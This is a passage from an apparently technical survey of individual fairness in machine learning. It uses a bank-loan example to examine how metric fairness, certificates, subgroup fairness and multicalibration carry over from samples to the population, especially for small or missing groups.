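The stricter limit can protect small groups better. Suppose the metric treats everyone as alike, and a bank refuses everyone in one group and approves everyone else. Allowing 1% of pairs to be unfair (α = 1%) permits this for a group of up to 0.5% of the population, but limiting the average violation in the population to 0.0005 permits it only for a group of up to 0.025%. The foreign-history applicants are a larger group than that, so the stricter limit would prevent the bank from treating them this way. But the classifier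 that uses the loan formula with v = −0.4 would still pass, because its average violation is only about 0.0003.

Linear predictors change gradually, but an employer might prefer a predictor that rejects nearly everyone below some quality score and accepts nearly everyone above it. Logistic predictors can do this because they pass the linear score through an S-shaped curve, whose steepness has an upper limit L. The curve makes the fairness constraints non-convex again. Rothblum and Yona solve this by searching a larger class of linear predictors in a space with infinitely many dimensions. This class contains a close approximation to every logistic predictor in the original class.

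Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed L, but its running time grows exponentially with L. With L = 3, which still gives a fairly gentle curve, and error terms of about 0.1, the sample size in their proof is of order 10^65. The result therefore shows that efficient learning is possible in principle, but it does not give a bank a usable guarantee for logistic regression. For perfect metric fairness, they prove that even simple learning tasks can be computationally infeasible.

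### Using the theorem to set sample sizes for subgroups

Balashankar and Lees tried to turn Theorem 1.3 into practical advice about which groups need more data. They used two standard datasets, German Credit and Adult, which contains census data on Americans' incomes. They trained a separate logistic regression for each subgroup. To bound the subgroup's Rademacher complexity, they multiplied the length of the longest feature vector in the subgroup by the length of the model's weight vector, then divided by the square root of the subgroup's size. They then used the theorem to rank the subgroups by the sample size each would need.

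| Dataset and subgroup | Complexity bound | People in the data | Rank by people (1 = fewest) | Rank by sample needed (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: black women | 0.113 | 2,129 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult: white women | 1.002 | 8,642 | 3 | 3 |
| Adult: black men | 2.998 | 2,616 | 2 | 4 |
| Adult: white men | 0.649 | 19,174 | 4 | 2 |
| German Credit: separated men | 1.776 | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| German Credit: separated or married women | 1.051 | 310 | 3 | 4 |
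| German Credit: single men | 0.349 | 548 | 4 | 2 |
| German Credit: married men | 0.001 | 92 | 2 | 1 |

Balashankar and Lees conclude that the Adult dataset needs more black men in particular, because they need the largest sample of any group but have the second smallest.

The advice may be sensible, but the theorem does not support it. Balashankar and Lees call their sample sizes lower bounds, the minimum needed to claim that a model is fair, but Theorem 1.3 gives a sufficient size. The table of sample sizes above shows that a sharper proof can reduce that size more than a thousandfold. Balashankar and Lees also give only a ranking because the theorem omits its constants, though Corollary 2.13 supplies them for linear predictors.

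Five of the eight complexity values are also uninformative because they are above 1/2, which the Rademacher complexity of a class of predictors with outputs between 0 and 1 cannot exceed. The bound of 2.998 for black men, for example, does not show how hard they are to learn. The value of 0.001 for married men implies that the model's weights are almost zero and that it gives all 92 men nearly the same score. The training procedure probably found little pattern in so few cases and chose heavy regularisation. A small sample could therefore make a group appear to need little data.

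The biggest problem for small groups is that applying the theorem to one group alone, such as black men, only gives a guarantee about pairs within that group. A classifier that refused all black men and approved everyone else would pass, because it treats all black men alike. Shah (2026) makes the same point in *Elicited Adaptation* about fairness rules that apply only within communities. Such rules allow a classifier to give everyone in one community a score of zero and everyone in another a score of one.

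### Later theory

The closest successor to Theorem 1.3 replaces the metric with people's judgements. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) ask a panel about pairs of people. For each pair, a panel member can require equal treatment, require that one person be treated at least as well as the other, or require nothing. The learning algorithm then limits the average amount by which the classifier's violations of these judgements exceed a slack γ. Jung and colleagues prove that this average carries over to the population, and describe their guarantee as somewhat tighter than Rothblum and Yona's.

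A test of the algorithm used judgements from 43 people about cases in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. These people differed greatly in what they considered fair, and a small fraction of the constraints caused most of the conflict with accuracy. Limiting the average violation still leaves small groups exposed. If a bank refuses a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants and approves everyone else, this adds at most 0.001 to the average violation, even if everyone on the panel objects.

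A guarantee can also exempt a share of people instead of a share of pairs. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) considers people who each face many decisions, and requires that everyone have about the same error rate across those decisions. Its guarantee for the population lets a small share of people have error rates that differ by more than the permitted amount. This makes it easier to see how many people may be left out, but they could still all belong to one group.

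Much of the recent work on generalisation concerns group fairness, including *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) and *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026). Small groups are the difficulty here too. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) lists "nonvanishing group mass" among the conditions for fairness to transfer to the population.

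Recent papers that use similar treatment often do not address generalisation. Shah calculates how far a classifier's scores must move when a community changes its standard of fairness, but only for a fixed pool of people, so the results do not extend to anyone outside it. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave a language model pairs of similar medical exam questions and told it to treat them consistently. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, but they did not report how often similar questions got inconsistent answers and offered no guarantee for new questions.

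*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter aim of a constraint that holds for practically everyone, though it constrains single data points rather than pairs. Its definition of successful learning also lets the constraint fail on a small share ε of the population. The paper shows that even this can be impossible to achieve if we also want the classifier's performance to approach the best possible at a predictable rate.

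Their example has a single number θ, which should be as close to 1 as possible but no larger than any value x in the population. The values lie between 0 and 1 and come arbitrarily close to 0, so the correct answer is θ = 0. A learner who sees only a sample will choose the smallest value in it. If the values are spread evenly, the smallest of 1,000 is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. If low values are so rare that the share of the population below x is about e^(−1/x), that bound rises to 0.17 for 1,000 values and is 0.08 for a million. We can make learning as slow as we like by making low values even rarer.

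Boero and colleagues trace the problem to cases that strongly affect the best solution but rarely appear in a sample. They give each data point a multiplier, which measures how much its constraint matters relative to the probability of sampling that point. Learning works if the multipliers have an upper limit. When they don't, Boero and colleagues impose one, which is equivalent to relaxing the constraint wherever the multiplier would exceed the limit. If the constraint is fairness, the points where it is relaxed could well be the members of a small group whose fair treatment would raise the classifier's loss considerably.

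## Exact fairness for everyone: why it is hard to learn and how it can be built in

Approximate metric fairness carries over to the population only because it leaves some pairs of people unprotected. To protect everyone, a bank needs a classifier that is exactly fair on the whole population. Rothblum and Yona proved that no fast algorithm can reliably find a useful one for every metric, even when a perfectly fair and perfectly accurate classifier exists.

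### Hidden counterparts

They prove Theorem 6.1 by supposing that people may have identical counterparts whom nobody can find. Suppose 100 yes-or-no features describe each applicant, all combinations are equally common, and the last feature alone determines who repays. A classifier that uses the last feature is perfectly accurate, but it may still be unfair.

The bank receives one of two kinds of metric. Under the first kind, every applicant is at distance 0 from one other applicant and at distance 1 from everyone else. One member of each pair at distance 0 repays and the other defaults. An exactly fair classifier must give both the same probability q, so it is wrong by 1 − q about the one who repays and by q about the one who defaults. These errors add up to 1 for any q, so every exactly fair classifier has an average error of 1/2, no better than a coin toss.

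Under the second kind of metric, nobody has a counterpart and everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else. Every classifier is then fair, including the perfectly accurate one.

The bank can compute the distance between any two people, but it cannot tell which kind of metric it has. Under the first kind, a person becomes their counterpart when the features on a secret list, drawn from the first 99, are flipped. The metric's public description contains only a scrambled version of this list, 200 bits long. To find the distance between two people with opposite outcomes, the bank lists the features on which they differ, scrambles that list with the same public procedure, and compares the result with the published string. If the two strings match, the distance is 0. Under the second kind, the published string is random. There are 2^200 possible strings and only 2^99 lists, so a random string is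 almost certainly not the scrambled version of any list.

The scrambling procedure is a pseudorandom generator, so no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random strings. Even a sample of a million applicants has a chance below one in 10^18 of containing a pair of counterparts, so the classifier that reads the last feature looks exactly fair on the sample under both kinds of metric.

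Suppose a fast learning algorithm finds an accurate classifier when the metric is of the second kind. It must do so about as often when the metric is of the first kind, because otherwise we could use its success rate to tell the two kinds apart. But under the first kind, every classifier that does better than random guessing is unfair. A fast algorithm that must always be exactly fair therefore has an error near 1/2 under both kinds, even though a perfect classifier exists under the second.

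The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. An algorithm that takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time would not disprove this assumption. With unlimited time, the bank could try all 2^99 lists.

Rothblum and Yona concede that their metrics are "arguably contrived". The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every metric, but a fast method may still exist for credit scores or other natural metrics. The same task is easy under approximate fairness because counterparts make up a tiny share of all pairs. For the same reason, a classifier can be approximately fair while treating every person differently from an identical counterpart.

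### Extending fair outputs to new people

Exact fairness on its own is easy to extend beyond the sample. Suppose the bank has given every person s in its sample a probability h(s), and these probabilities are fair for every pair in the sample. It can then give a new applicant x the probability

h̃(x) = min over sample members s of [h(s) + d(x, s)], capped at 1.

Each term in the brackets is the highest probability x can have that is still fair compared with s. The formula therefore gives x the highest probability that is fair compared with everyone in the sample. It is called the McShane extension, after Edward McShane, who published it in 1934.

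The fairness check takes three steps:

1. People in the sample keep their probabilities. For a sample member t, the term for t itself is h(t) + 0, and no other term is smaller, because h(t) ≤ h(s) + d(t, s) for every s.
2. For any two people x and x', let s be the sample member who gives the minimum for x'. By the triangle inequality, d(x, s) ≤ d(x', s) + d(x, x'). So h̃(x) ≤ h(s) + d(x, s) ≤ h̃(x') + d(x, x').
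3. The same argument with x and x' swapped shows that their probabilities differ by at most d(x, x'). The cap at 1 can only bring them closer together.

This rule never violates fairness, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule described earlier can violate it by up to 2ε. This rule is also consistent with Rothblum and Yona's statement that exact fairness does not generalise, because their statement is about a classifier whose outputs training has already fixed for everyone, such as the loan formula with v = −0.4. Here the bank keeps that classifier's outputs on the sample and replaces its outputs everywhere else.

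A mirror-image formula, the maximum of h(s) − d(x, s) with a floor at 0, gives the lowest fair probability. Together, the two formulas show how far fairness protects a group missing from the sample. Suppose the regulator decides that a foreign credit history adds 0.1 to the distance between two applicants. A foreign-history applicant has a score of 0.6, and the sample contains a domestic applicant with the same score and a probability of 0.7. The foreign-history applicant must then get a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, which rules out the 0.3 that the loan formula gave with v = −0.4.

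If the regulator instead puts the group at distance 1 from everyone in the sample, the highest fair probability is 1 and the lowest is 0. The McShane extension, which approves every member, and its mirror image, which refuses every member, are then both exactly fair.

The same thing happens with the hidden counterparts. A new applicant whose counterpart is in the sample gets the counterpart's probability, which is wrong. All other new applicants are at distance 1 from everyone in the sample, so they get a probability of 1, and half of them default. The extended classifier is exactly fair under both kinds of metric and can be perfectly accurate on the sample, but its error on new people is about 1/2.

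Accuracy can suffer in ordinary cases too, because few people may have a close neighbour in the sample. Suppose applicants have ten features, each between 0 and 1, and the distance between two applicants is their largest difference in any one feature. To have someone within 0.1 of every possible applicant, the bank would need a sample of at least 5^10 people, or about 9.8 million.

### Constraining the weights

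If the bank uses a linear formula, it can check fairness for everyone by examining the weights. Suppose the metric adds up the differences between two people's features, each multiplied by a weight. The formula is exactly fair if none of its weights is larger, ignoring signs, than the metric's weight for the same feature. In the original loan example, the metric has a weight of 1 on the score and 0 on the foreign-history flag. The formula's weight of 0.5 on the score is therefore acceptable, but v, its weight on the flag, must be 0. The bank can impose this even if its data include no foreign-history applicants.

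Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, instead start with a finished model and look for the smallest metric under which it is fair, so that people can judge whether that metric is reasonable. For a linear model, the smallest such metric uses the absolute values of the model's weights. With v = −0.4, it puts a foreign history at a distance of 0.4 from a domestic one. A regulator could object to that distance without any data on the group.

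A neural network has too many weights to read this way, but developers can limit its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A network is a chain of layers, so its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If three layers have constants of 2, 1.5 and 0.3, two people's outputs can differ by at most 0.9 times the distance between their inputs.

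This bound can be far too high, because the pair of inputs that one layer stretches most need not be the pair the next layer stretches most. Limiting the product may therefore exclude accurate networks that are fair. The metric is also a problem. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, note that earlier methods for proving a network stable over all inputs handled only standard geometric distances, which may not match the regulator's idea of similarity.

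### Smoothing a model with noise

Yeom and Fredrikson show how to make any existing classifier exactly fair by adding noise, a method called randomised smoothing. The bank makes many noisy copies of an applicant's features, runs the classifier on each, and uses the share of approvals as the applicant's probability of approval. The noisy copies of two similar applicants largely overlap, so their approval shares must be close.

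Suppose the bank approves everyone with a repayment score of at least 0.5, and the metric is the difference in scores. The theorem requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4. An applicant with a score of 0.5 then has a 50% chance of getting a loan, and one with a score of 0.6 has a 59.9% chance. The difference of 9.9 percentage points is just within the limit of 10. But the safest applicant, with a score of 1, now has only an 89% chance of getting a loan.

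A computer can only approximate the share of approvals by drawing a finite number of copies. With 100,000 copies per person, the chance that any two given people's approximate shares differ by more than their distance plus 0.01 is at most 0.018%.

Yeom and Fredrikson tested smoothing on four datasets. On three of them, plain logistic regression was within 1.5 percentage points of the neural network's accuracy, so these results give little evidence of how much accuracy a complex model loses when smoothed. The fourth dataset is used to detect epileptic seizures from brain-wave recordings. On it, the network was 96.6% accurate and logistic regression 82.2%. Smoothing the network with Gaussian noise lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 points under two of the three types of metric.

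These accuracy figures count a prediction as correct if the more probable answer is right. A bank that decides the same way, by approving everyone above 50%, loses the fairness guarantee, because two applicants at 49.9% and 50.1% get opposite decisions. To keep the guarantee, the bank must approve each applicant at random with their smoothed probability, and some good applicants will be refused.

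The metric in these tests is also unsuitable for a group missing from the training data. Yeom and Fredrikson set its weights in proportion to those of a logistic regression trained on that same data. If every applicant in the data has a domestic history, the regression cannot estimate a weight for the foreign-history flag.

### Certificates for one person at a time

Another approach is to prove, for a particular person, that nobody similar would get a different decision. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) let a regulator define similarity with a logical rule. For example, two people might count as similar if they share all categorical features except race and their numerical features differ by at most a set amount.

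In this method, a data producer trains a network, the encoder, to turn each person's features into a short list of numbers, so that similar people get nearly the same list. For a given person, the producer then computes a box that contains the lists of everyone similar, including possible combinations of features that no real person has. The bank trains its classifier on the lists and tries to prove that the classifier makes the same decision everywhere in the box. If it succeeds, the person has a certificate that everyone similar to them gets the same decision.

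The table shows results on people who were not in the training data, for a rule that combines categorical and numerical similarity. "Ordinary" means the same procedure trained without the fairness term.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary | Certified, fair | Accuracy, fair | Change in accuracy from ordinary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 81.3% | −2.0 |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 63.7% | −1.9 |
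| Crime | 6.2% | 63.3% | 81.5% | −2.9 |
| German Credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% | −6.0 |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 0 |
| Law School | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.5% | +0.1 |

Accuracy falls by zero to six percentage points. The certified shares are lower bounds, because the box also contains lists that don't belong to anyone similar, and a proof can fail on those. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low figure for Law School to a training setting that enforced fairness only weakly.

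In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021), Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues extended the idea to photographs, using a generative model to describe which images count as similar. They report that certified fairness rose by up to 90% with little loss of accuracy.

These certificates can reveal unfairness to a group with no members in the sample, because they also involve comparing real people with imaginary ones. Suppose the bank approves applicants when the loan formula gives at least 0.5. With v = −0.4, it approves domestic applicants with scores of at least 0.2, but foreign-history applicants only with a perfect score of 1. If the regulator's rule ignores the flag, every domestic applicant with a score of at least 0.2 but below 1 has an imaginary foreign-history twin whom the bank would refuse, so none of these domestic applicants can get a certificate. If scores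 are spread evenly, they make up 80% of the sample, and the bank would notice the problem immediately.

This works only if the flag is one of the features and the rule ignores it. If the group is an unusual combination of ordinary features, the rule may treat its members as different from everyone in the sample, so no certificate compares them with anyone there. Even a high certified share doesn't guarantee that the group is covered. On Adult, 2.4% of people have no certificate, and a group making up 0.1% of people could be entirely among them. However, the bank can try to certify each new applicant on arrival, which took Ruoss and colleagues an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds, depending on the dataset.

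### Certificates for every possible pair

To protect a group that resembles nobody in the sample, the bank needs a proof that covers pairs of people who are both missing from it. Benussi and colleagues search over all possible pairs within a chosen distance of each other and bound the largest difference in the network's outputs. They replace the curve that describes each artificial neuron with straight segments just above and below it. This turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. The software can stop at any time and still give a valid upper bound on the difference.

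This is the guarantee that a small missing group needs, but it takes a lot of computation. Benussi and colleagues report certificates for networks with up to thousands of neurons. Wicker also worked on that paper, but *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) reports that such methods scale only to a few dozen hidden neurons, and that training a network with 32 of them can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors.

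They also argue that covering every possible input wastes effort on people who will never apply, such as a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. They instead start from the sample and consider every population that can be reached by moving people's features an average distance of at most γ. For each person, they take the largest difference in output between that person and anyone similar. The certificate is an upper bound on the average of these differences in the population where that average is largest. To compute it quickly, they enclose all people similar to a given person in a box and pass the box's limits through the network, which takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

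How well this protects a missing group depends on how far its members are from the sample. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the certificate bounds the average difference at 0.02. Suppose also that the network gives similar members of a missing group probabilities 0.4 apart, and that the group is too unlike the sample for any direct comparison. If its members' features are 0.1 away from those of people in the sample, the certificate has to cover a population in which a tenth of people have moved into the group. The average difference there would be at least 0.04, which is above the bound, so the network would fail. If the group is 1 away, only 1% of people can move into it. They add just 0.004 to the average, so the network could still pass.

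In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) try to avoid the work of checking a trained network. They report that Fairify, a program that looks for proofs of fairness, verified none of the 25 trained classifiers its developers tested. It found violations in 19 and reached no conclusion on six. Zhang and Sun therefore start with an untrained network, which Fairify can verify, and try to keep it fair at every training step. On census data this took 38 minutes, but the untrained network was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

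During training, Zhang and Sun randomly replace some people's sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, so that on average the network learns nothing from these attributes. In nine tests on six datasets, changing a sensitive attribute never changed the decision for anyone in the test data. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.2%, with the largest drop, 4.8 percentage points, on COMPAS. In one comparison, Zhang and Sun report that Ruoss and colleagues' method treats only 51.1% of people in the Law School data fairly. This is exactly the share that Ruoss and colleagues could certify, so the true figure is probably higher.

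Zhang and Sun prove only that each training step is fair on average over the random replacements, and their proof treats each step as so small that its effect is linear. This is weaker than their claim that the method is the first to guarantee fairness over all inputs for an accurate network. Lv and colleagues also cite the method among recent ones with provable guarantees. Small errors could build up over thousands of steps, and Zhang and Sun did not verify the trained networks. The guarantee also covers only attributes listed as sensitive, so a foreign credit history would have to be on the list.

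### When the metric is wrong for the missing group

All of these methods enforce whatever similarity rule they are given. Ruoss and colleagues warn that even a diligent regulator may unconsciously build bias into the rule. Benussi and colleagues use metrics learnt from data, which contain no direct evidence about a group the data leaves out.

With the wrong metric, a guarantee of exact fairness can prevent the bank from correcting an injustice. In the earlier example of foreign records that leave out some repayments, fairness requires v = 0.1 to correct for the gap. But if the regulator doesn't know about the gap and measures distance by scores alone, only v = 0 can be certified.

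Even under a metric that everyone accepts, treating similar people similarly doesn't make a classifier accurate for the missing group. Suppose that 70% of domestic applicants with a score of 0.6 repay, compared with 90% of foreign-history applicants with the same score. The regulator may still want equal scores to get equal treatment, so that credit does not depend on where people have lived. A classifier that is exactly fair, and is accurate for domestic applicants, then predicts a 70% chance of repayment for both groups at that score, which is 20 percentage points too low for foreign-history applicants. The bank cannot detect this error from its sample, which contains no repayment records for foreign-history applicants.

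## Guarantees for a fixed list of groups

Approximate metric fairness allows a classifier to treat some fraction of pairs unfairly, without restricting which ones, and exact fairness for everyone is hard to combine with accuracy. Another approach is to list groups in advance and require the classifier to be fair to each of them on average. The list can contain millions of overlapping groups, such as women over sixty, women over sixty who rent, and renters with a foreign credit history.

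### Unfairness hidden at intersections

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) explain why a short list of groups is not enough. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are black and half are white, and half of each are men. The bank approves all black men and all white women and refuses everyone else. It then approves 50% of men, of women, of black applicants and of white applicants. Checking race and gender separately reveals no disparity, although the bank refuses every black woman.

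The obvious remedy is to add the intersections to the list, but they multiply quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if a group may leave any attribute open. Kearns and colleagues go further and allow infinite lists, such as every group that a linear rule on the protected attributes can pick out. For each group on the list, their version of statistical parity requires

p · |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ a fixed limit,

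where p is the group's share of the population. They call this subgroup fairness, and define a second version for false positive rates.

A finite sample can be enough even if the list of groups is infinite. To estimate the left-hand side to within ε for every listed group and every classifier at once, the bank needs a sample of order (D₁ + D₂)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where D₁ and D₂ are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and of the groups. The VC dimension measures how complex a set of yes-or-no rules is. For linear rules on 18 attributes, it is only 19.

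Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally as hard as agnostic learning, the task of finding the rule in a class that best fits noisy labels. No known algorithm solves this task quickly in every case, even for simple combinations of attributes, but ordinary regression often does it well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues therefore train the classifier as a game between an "auditor" and a "learner". In each round, the auditor looks for the group with the largest violation, and the learner adds a penalty for that group and retrains. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

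They tested this on the dataset of 1,994 American communities mentioned earlier, predicting which communities have high rates of violent crime. Always predicting low crime gives an error of about 30%. Their method produced classifiers ranging from one with about 21% error and no measured unfairness to one with about 12% error and unfairness of 0.025. They trained and measured on the same communities, so the experiment does not show how well fairness carries over to new ones.

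*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) replaces the regression with an exact search, which can take exponential time. Each time the solver produces a candidate classifier, the search finds the worst-treated group and adds a constraint for it if the violation is too large. The method often needed fewer than ten of these constraints, even though the full list was exponentially long.

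### Metric multifairness

Subgroup fairness compares approval or error rates and does not use a similarity metric. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, apply the same idea to metric fairness. Their list C contains sets of pairs rather than sets of people. One set might contain every pair of a renter and a homeowner with similar incomes. A classifier h is metric multifair if, for every set S on the list,

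average of |h(x) − h(x')| over S ≤ average of d(x, x') over S + τ,

where τ is a small slack. (They let outputs run from −1 to 1 and distances from 0 to 2, and halving both gives the scale used here.) If every single pair were its own set, and τ were zero, this would be perfect metric fairness.

An unfair formula can pass if the sets on the list are poorly chosen. Take the loan formula with v = −0.4, which cuts the probability of every foreign-history applicant by 0.4, and suppose repayment scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. If the only set on the list pairs foreign-history applicants with domestic ones, the average distance is 0.33 and the average difference in probability is 0.40. With τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.43, so the formula passes even though it treats pairs with similar scores unfairly. The many pairs with very different scores raise the average distance, which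 raises the limit.

If the list also includes the set of pairs whose scores are within 0.1 of each other, the formula fails. The average distance in that set is only about 0.05, which lowers the limit to 0.15, while the average difference in probability is still 0.40. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum make the same point about race. If one group has better credit on average, comparing only the two whole groups may even allow a bank to treat unqualified members of the first better than qualified members of the second. They therefore want the list to contain every set that a simple rule can describe, such as a combination of a few features or a short decision tree.

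They also assume that nobody can write down the metric. Instead, experts judge a random sample of pairs, and their judgements may be noisy as long as they are right on average. To learn from such a sample, every set on the list must contain at least a share γ of the pairs drawn. (This γ is a minimum size, unlike the slack γ in approximate metric fairness.) The number of judged pairs needed is then of order

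log(|C|/δ) / (γτ²),

where |C| is the number of sets on the list and δ is the probability of failure. The formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which roughly log(|C|/δ)/τ² pairs from each set are enough to estimate all the averages to within τ at once. Only a share γ of random pairs falls into the smallest set, so the total is larger by a factor of 1/γ.

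Suppose a set contains the pairs whose first person belongs to a group that makes up 1% of the population and whose second belongs to a group that makes up 10%. A random pair falls in this set with probability 0.01 × 0.1, so γ = 0.001. For τ = 0.1, a million sets and 95% confidence, each set needs about 1,700 pairs. Since only one random pair in 1,000 falls in this set, that requires about 1.7 million judged pairs in total.

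Lengthening the list of sets raises the number of judged pairs required only slowly. With 50 yes-or-no features, combinations of up to four features describe about 3.8 million groups, and comparing each group with every other gives about 15 trillion sets. The formula then requires 3.3 million judged pairs, about twice as many as for a million sets. Including a small set raises the requirement much more. Pairs of a foreign-history and a domestic applicant with scores within 0.1 of each other make up only about 0.019% of random pairs, so including this set among a million raises the requirement to about 9 million judged pairs.

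### What individuals gain, and how the algorithm works

A condition on averages can also limit unfairness to individual pairs. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum's Proposition 1 shows that if the average distance in a listed set is at most ε, then for any share q, the difference in output exceeds the distance by no more than (ε + τ)/q for at least 1 − q of the pairs. This follows because the average difference in output is at most ε + τ, so at most a share q of pairs can have outputs that differ by more than (ε + τ)/q.

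With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the difference in predicted probabilities exceeds the pair's distance by no more than 0.3 for at least half of the pairs. For 90% of the pairs, the proposition gives a limit of 1.5, which is useless because probabilities never differ by more than 1. If ε and τ are both 0.01, the limit for 90% of pairs is 0.2, but cutting τ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the required sample by 100.

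The slack τ also allows a classifier to mistreat part of a listed group. Suppose τ = 0.1 and everyone in a set is alike under the metric. The bank can refuse a tenth of the group and approve everyone else, for an average difference of exactly 0.1. The guarantee rules this out if the refused tenth is itself on the list.

For linear predictors, the algorithm is a form of gradient descent. At each step, it checks whether any listed set has an estimated average difference that exceeds its average distance by more than 0.8τ. If one does, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that excess. Otherwise, it adjusts them to improve accuracy. It then averages the weights from the steps at which it found no such set. The estimates are accurate to within 0.2τ, so the true excess for each of those weight vectors is at most τ on every listed set. The same is true of their average, because the excess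 is a convex function of the weights. The result is nearly as accurate as the best linear predictor that satisfies the conditions with no slack.

The number of steps does not depend on the length of the list, but each step has to search the list, and checking 15 trillion sets one by one is impractical. A good agnostic learner can speed up the search, as in subgroup fairness. Some help of this kind is necessary because, if one-way functions exist, no algorithm can find accurate metric-multifair predictions for every list in time polynomial in the logarithm of the list's length.

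A bank can use the same algorithm to repair an existing model. The algorithm takes the model's predictions for N people and finds the closest predictions that satisfy the conditions, without needing the original training data. The guarantee then covers only those N people, because the output, like that of Dwork and colleagues' linear program, is a table with no predictions for anyone else.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum also prove that, for useful predictions, the number of judged pairs has to grow with the logarithm of the list's length. For fixed γ and τ, if an algorithm guarantees metric multifairness for every list but uses fewer than on the order of log|C| judged pairs, its predictions are, in the worst case, barely better than those it could make with no judgements. In their proof, the metric encodes a secret rule, one of 2ⁿ possibilities, and each judged pair reveals at most one bit about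 it. Until the learner has about n useful pairs, several rules still fit what it has seen, and it has to be fair under all of them, which makes its predictions less accurate.

### Multicalibration

The classifier at the end of the previous section predicted a 70% chance of repayment for foreign-history applicants of whom 90% repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) address such errors in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* with a condition they call multicalibration. Among the members of each listed group who receive the same prediction v, the share who repay must be close to v.

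If foreign-history applicants are on the list, the bank has to raise its prediction for them to about 90%. This can conflict with metric fairness. For example, a regulator who wants applicants with equal scores to be treated equally sets the distance between the two kinds of applicant to zero, so the bank cannot predict 70% for one and 90% for the other. The conflict disappears if the regulator defines distance as the difference in true repayment probabilities, a definition that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider natural in many applications.

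Predictions can be calibrated for a large group and still be unfair to some of its members. Suppose few members of a community repay their loans, and a bank assigns every member the community's average chance of repayment. The predictions are calibrated for the community, but creditworthy members cannot get loans. If a simple rule identifies those members, multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated for them too.

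To achieve multicalibration, the learning algorithm looks for a listed group and a predicted value where the outcomes differ from the prediction, corrects those predictions and repeats. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds. Multicalibration therefore reduces accuracy very little, if at all, whereas equal approval rates can require a bank to deviate from accurate predictions.

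The original method needs a lot of data, though. Its bound on the sample size is of order log|C|/(α^5.5 · γ^1.5), where |C| is the number of groups, α is the allowed error and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. For a million groups, α = 0.1 and γ = 1%, this is more than 4 billion people, ignoring constant factors.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how fast the number of people the bank needs grows as the allowed error ε shrinks. It measures error by adding up a group's errors at each predicted value, weighted by the share of the population they affect, and taking the group with the largest total. If the list of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε, the bank needs about ε⁻³ people, apart from logarithmic factors. If the list has a fixed length, about ε⁻² are enough. For ε = 0.01, these rates give a million people for the growing list and 10,000 for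 the fixed one.

With a fixed list, the bank can sort people by which groups they belong to and predict the average outcome for each combination. Ten groups give at most 1,024 combinations, however small ε is. The lower bound for growing lists uses a population with m kinds of people, whose true probabilities rise in small steps from one kind to the next, and m is roughly 1/ε. A fairly short list of groups forces the learner to find most of these probabilities to within about 1/m. That takes about m² observations of each kind, or m³ in total.

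*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends this to predictions that depend on one another, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's stay in hospital. For k ≥ 2 such quantities, the number of people needed is about ε^−(k+2). At ε = 0.01, two quantities need about 100 million people and three need about 10 billion. Predicting only the variance would not avoid this requirement, because variance can be impossible to calibrate on its own. If one kind of patient always stays one day, another always stays two, and the two kinds are equally common, the variance is zero within each kind but 1/4 for both together, so no single variance prediction is right for all three groups.

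### What weighting by group size does

Both subgroup fairness and the 2026 measure of multicalibration multiply a group's unfairness by its share of the population. If the limit for subgroup fairness is 0.01, the approval rate of a group that makes up 10% of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 10 percentage points. For a group that makes up 1% or less, the limit allows any gap. In the crime experiment, a classifier with unfairness of 0.025 could label all the communities in a group of about 50 low-crime communities as high-crime.

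With this weighting, a small group's absence from the training data barely changes the estimate, so the guarantees carry over to the population as easily as average accuracy does. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows a classifier to ignore small groups, and argue that this is statistically necessary.

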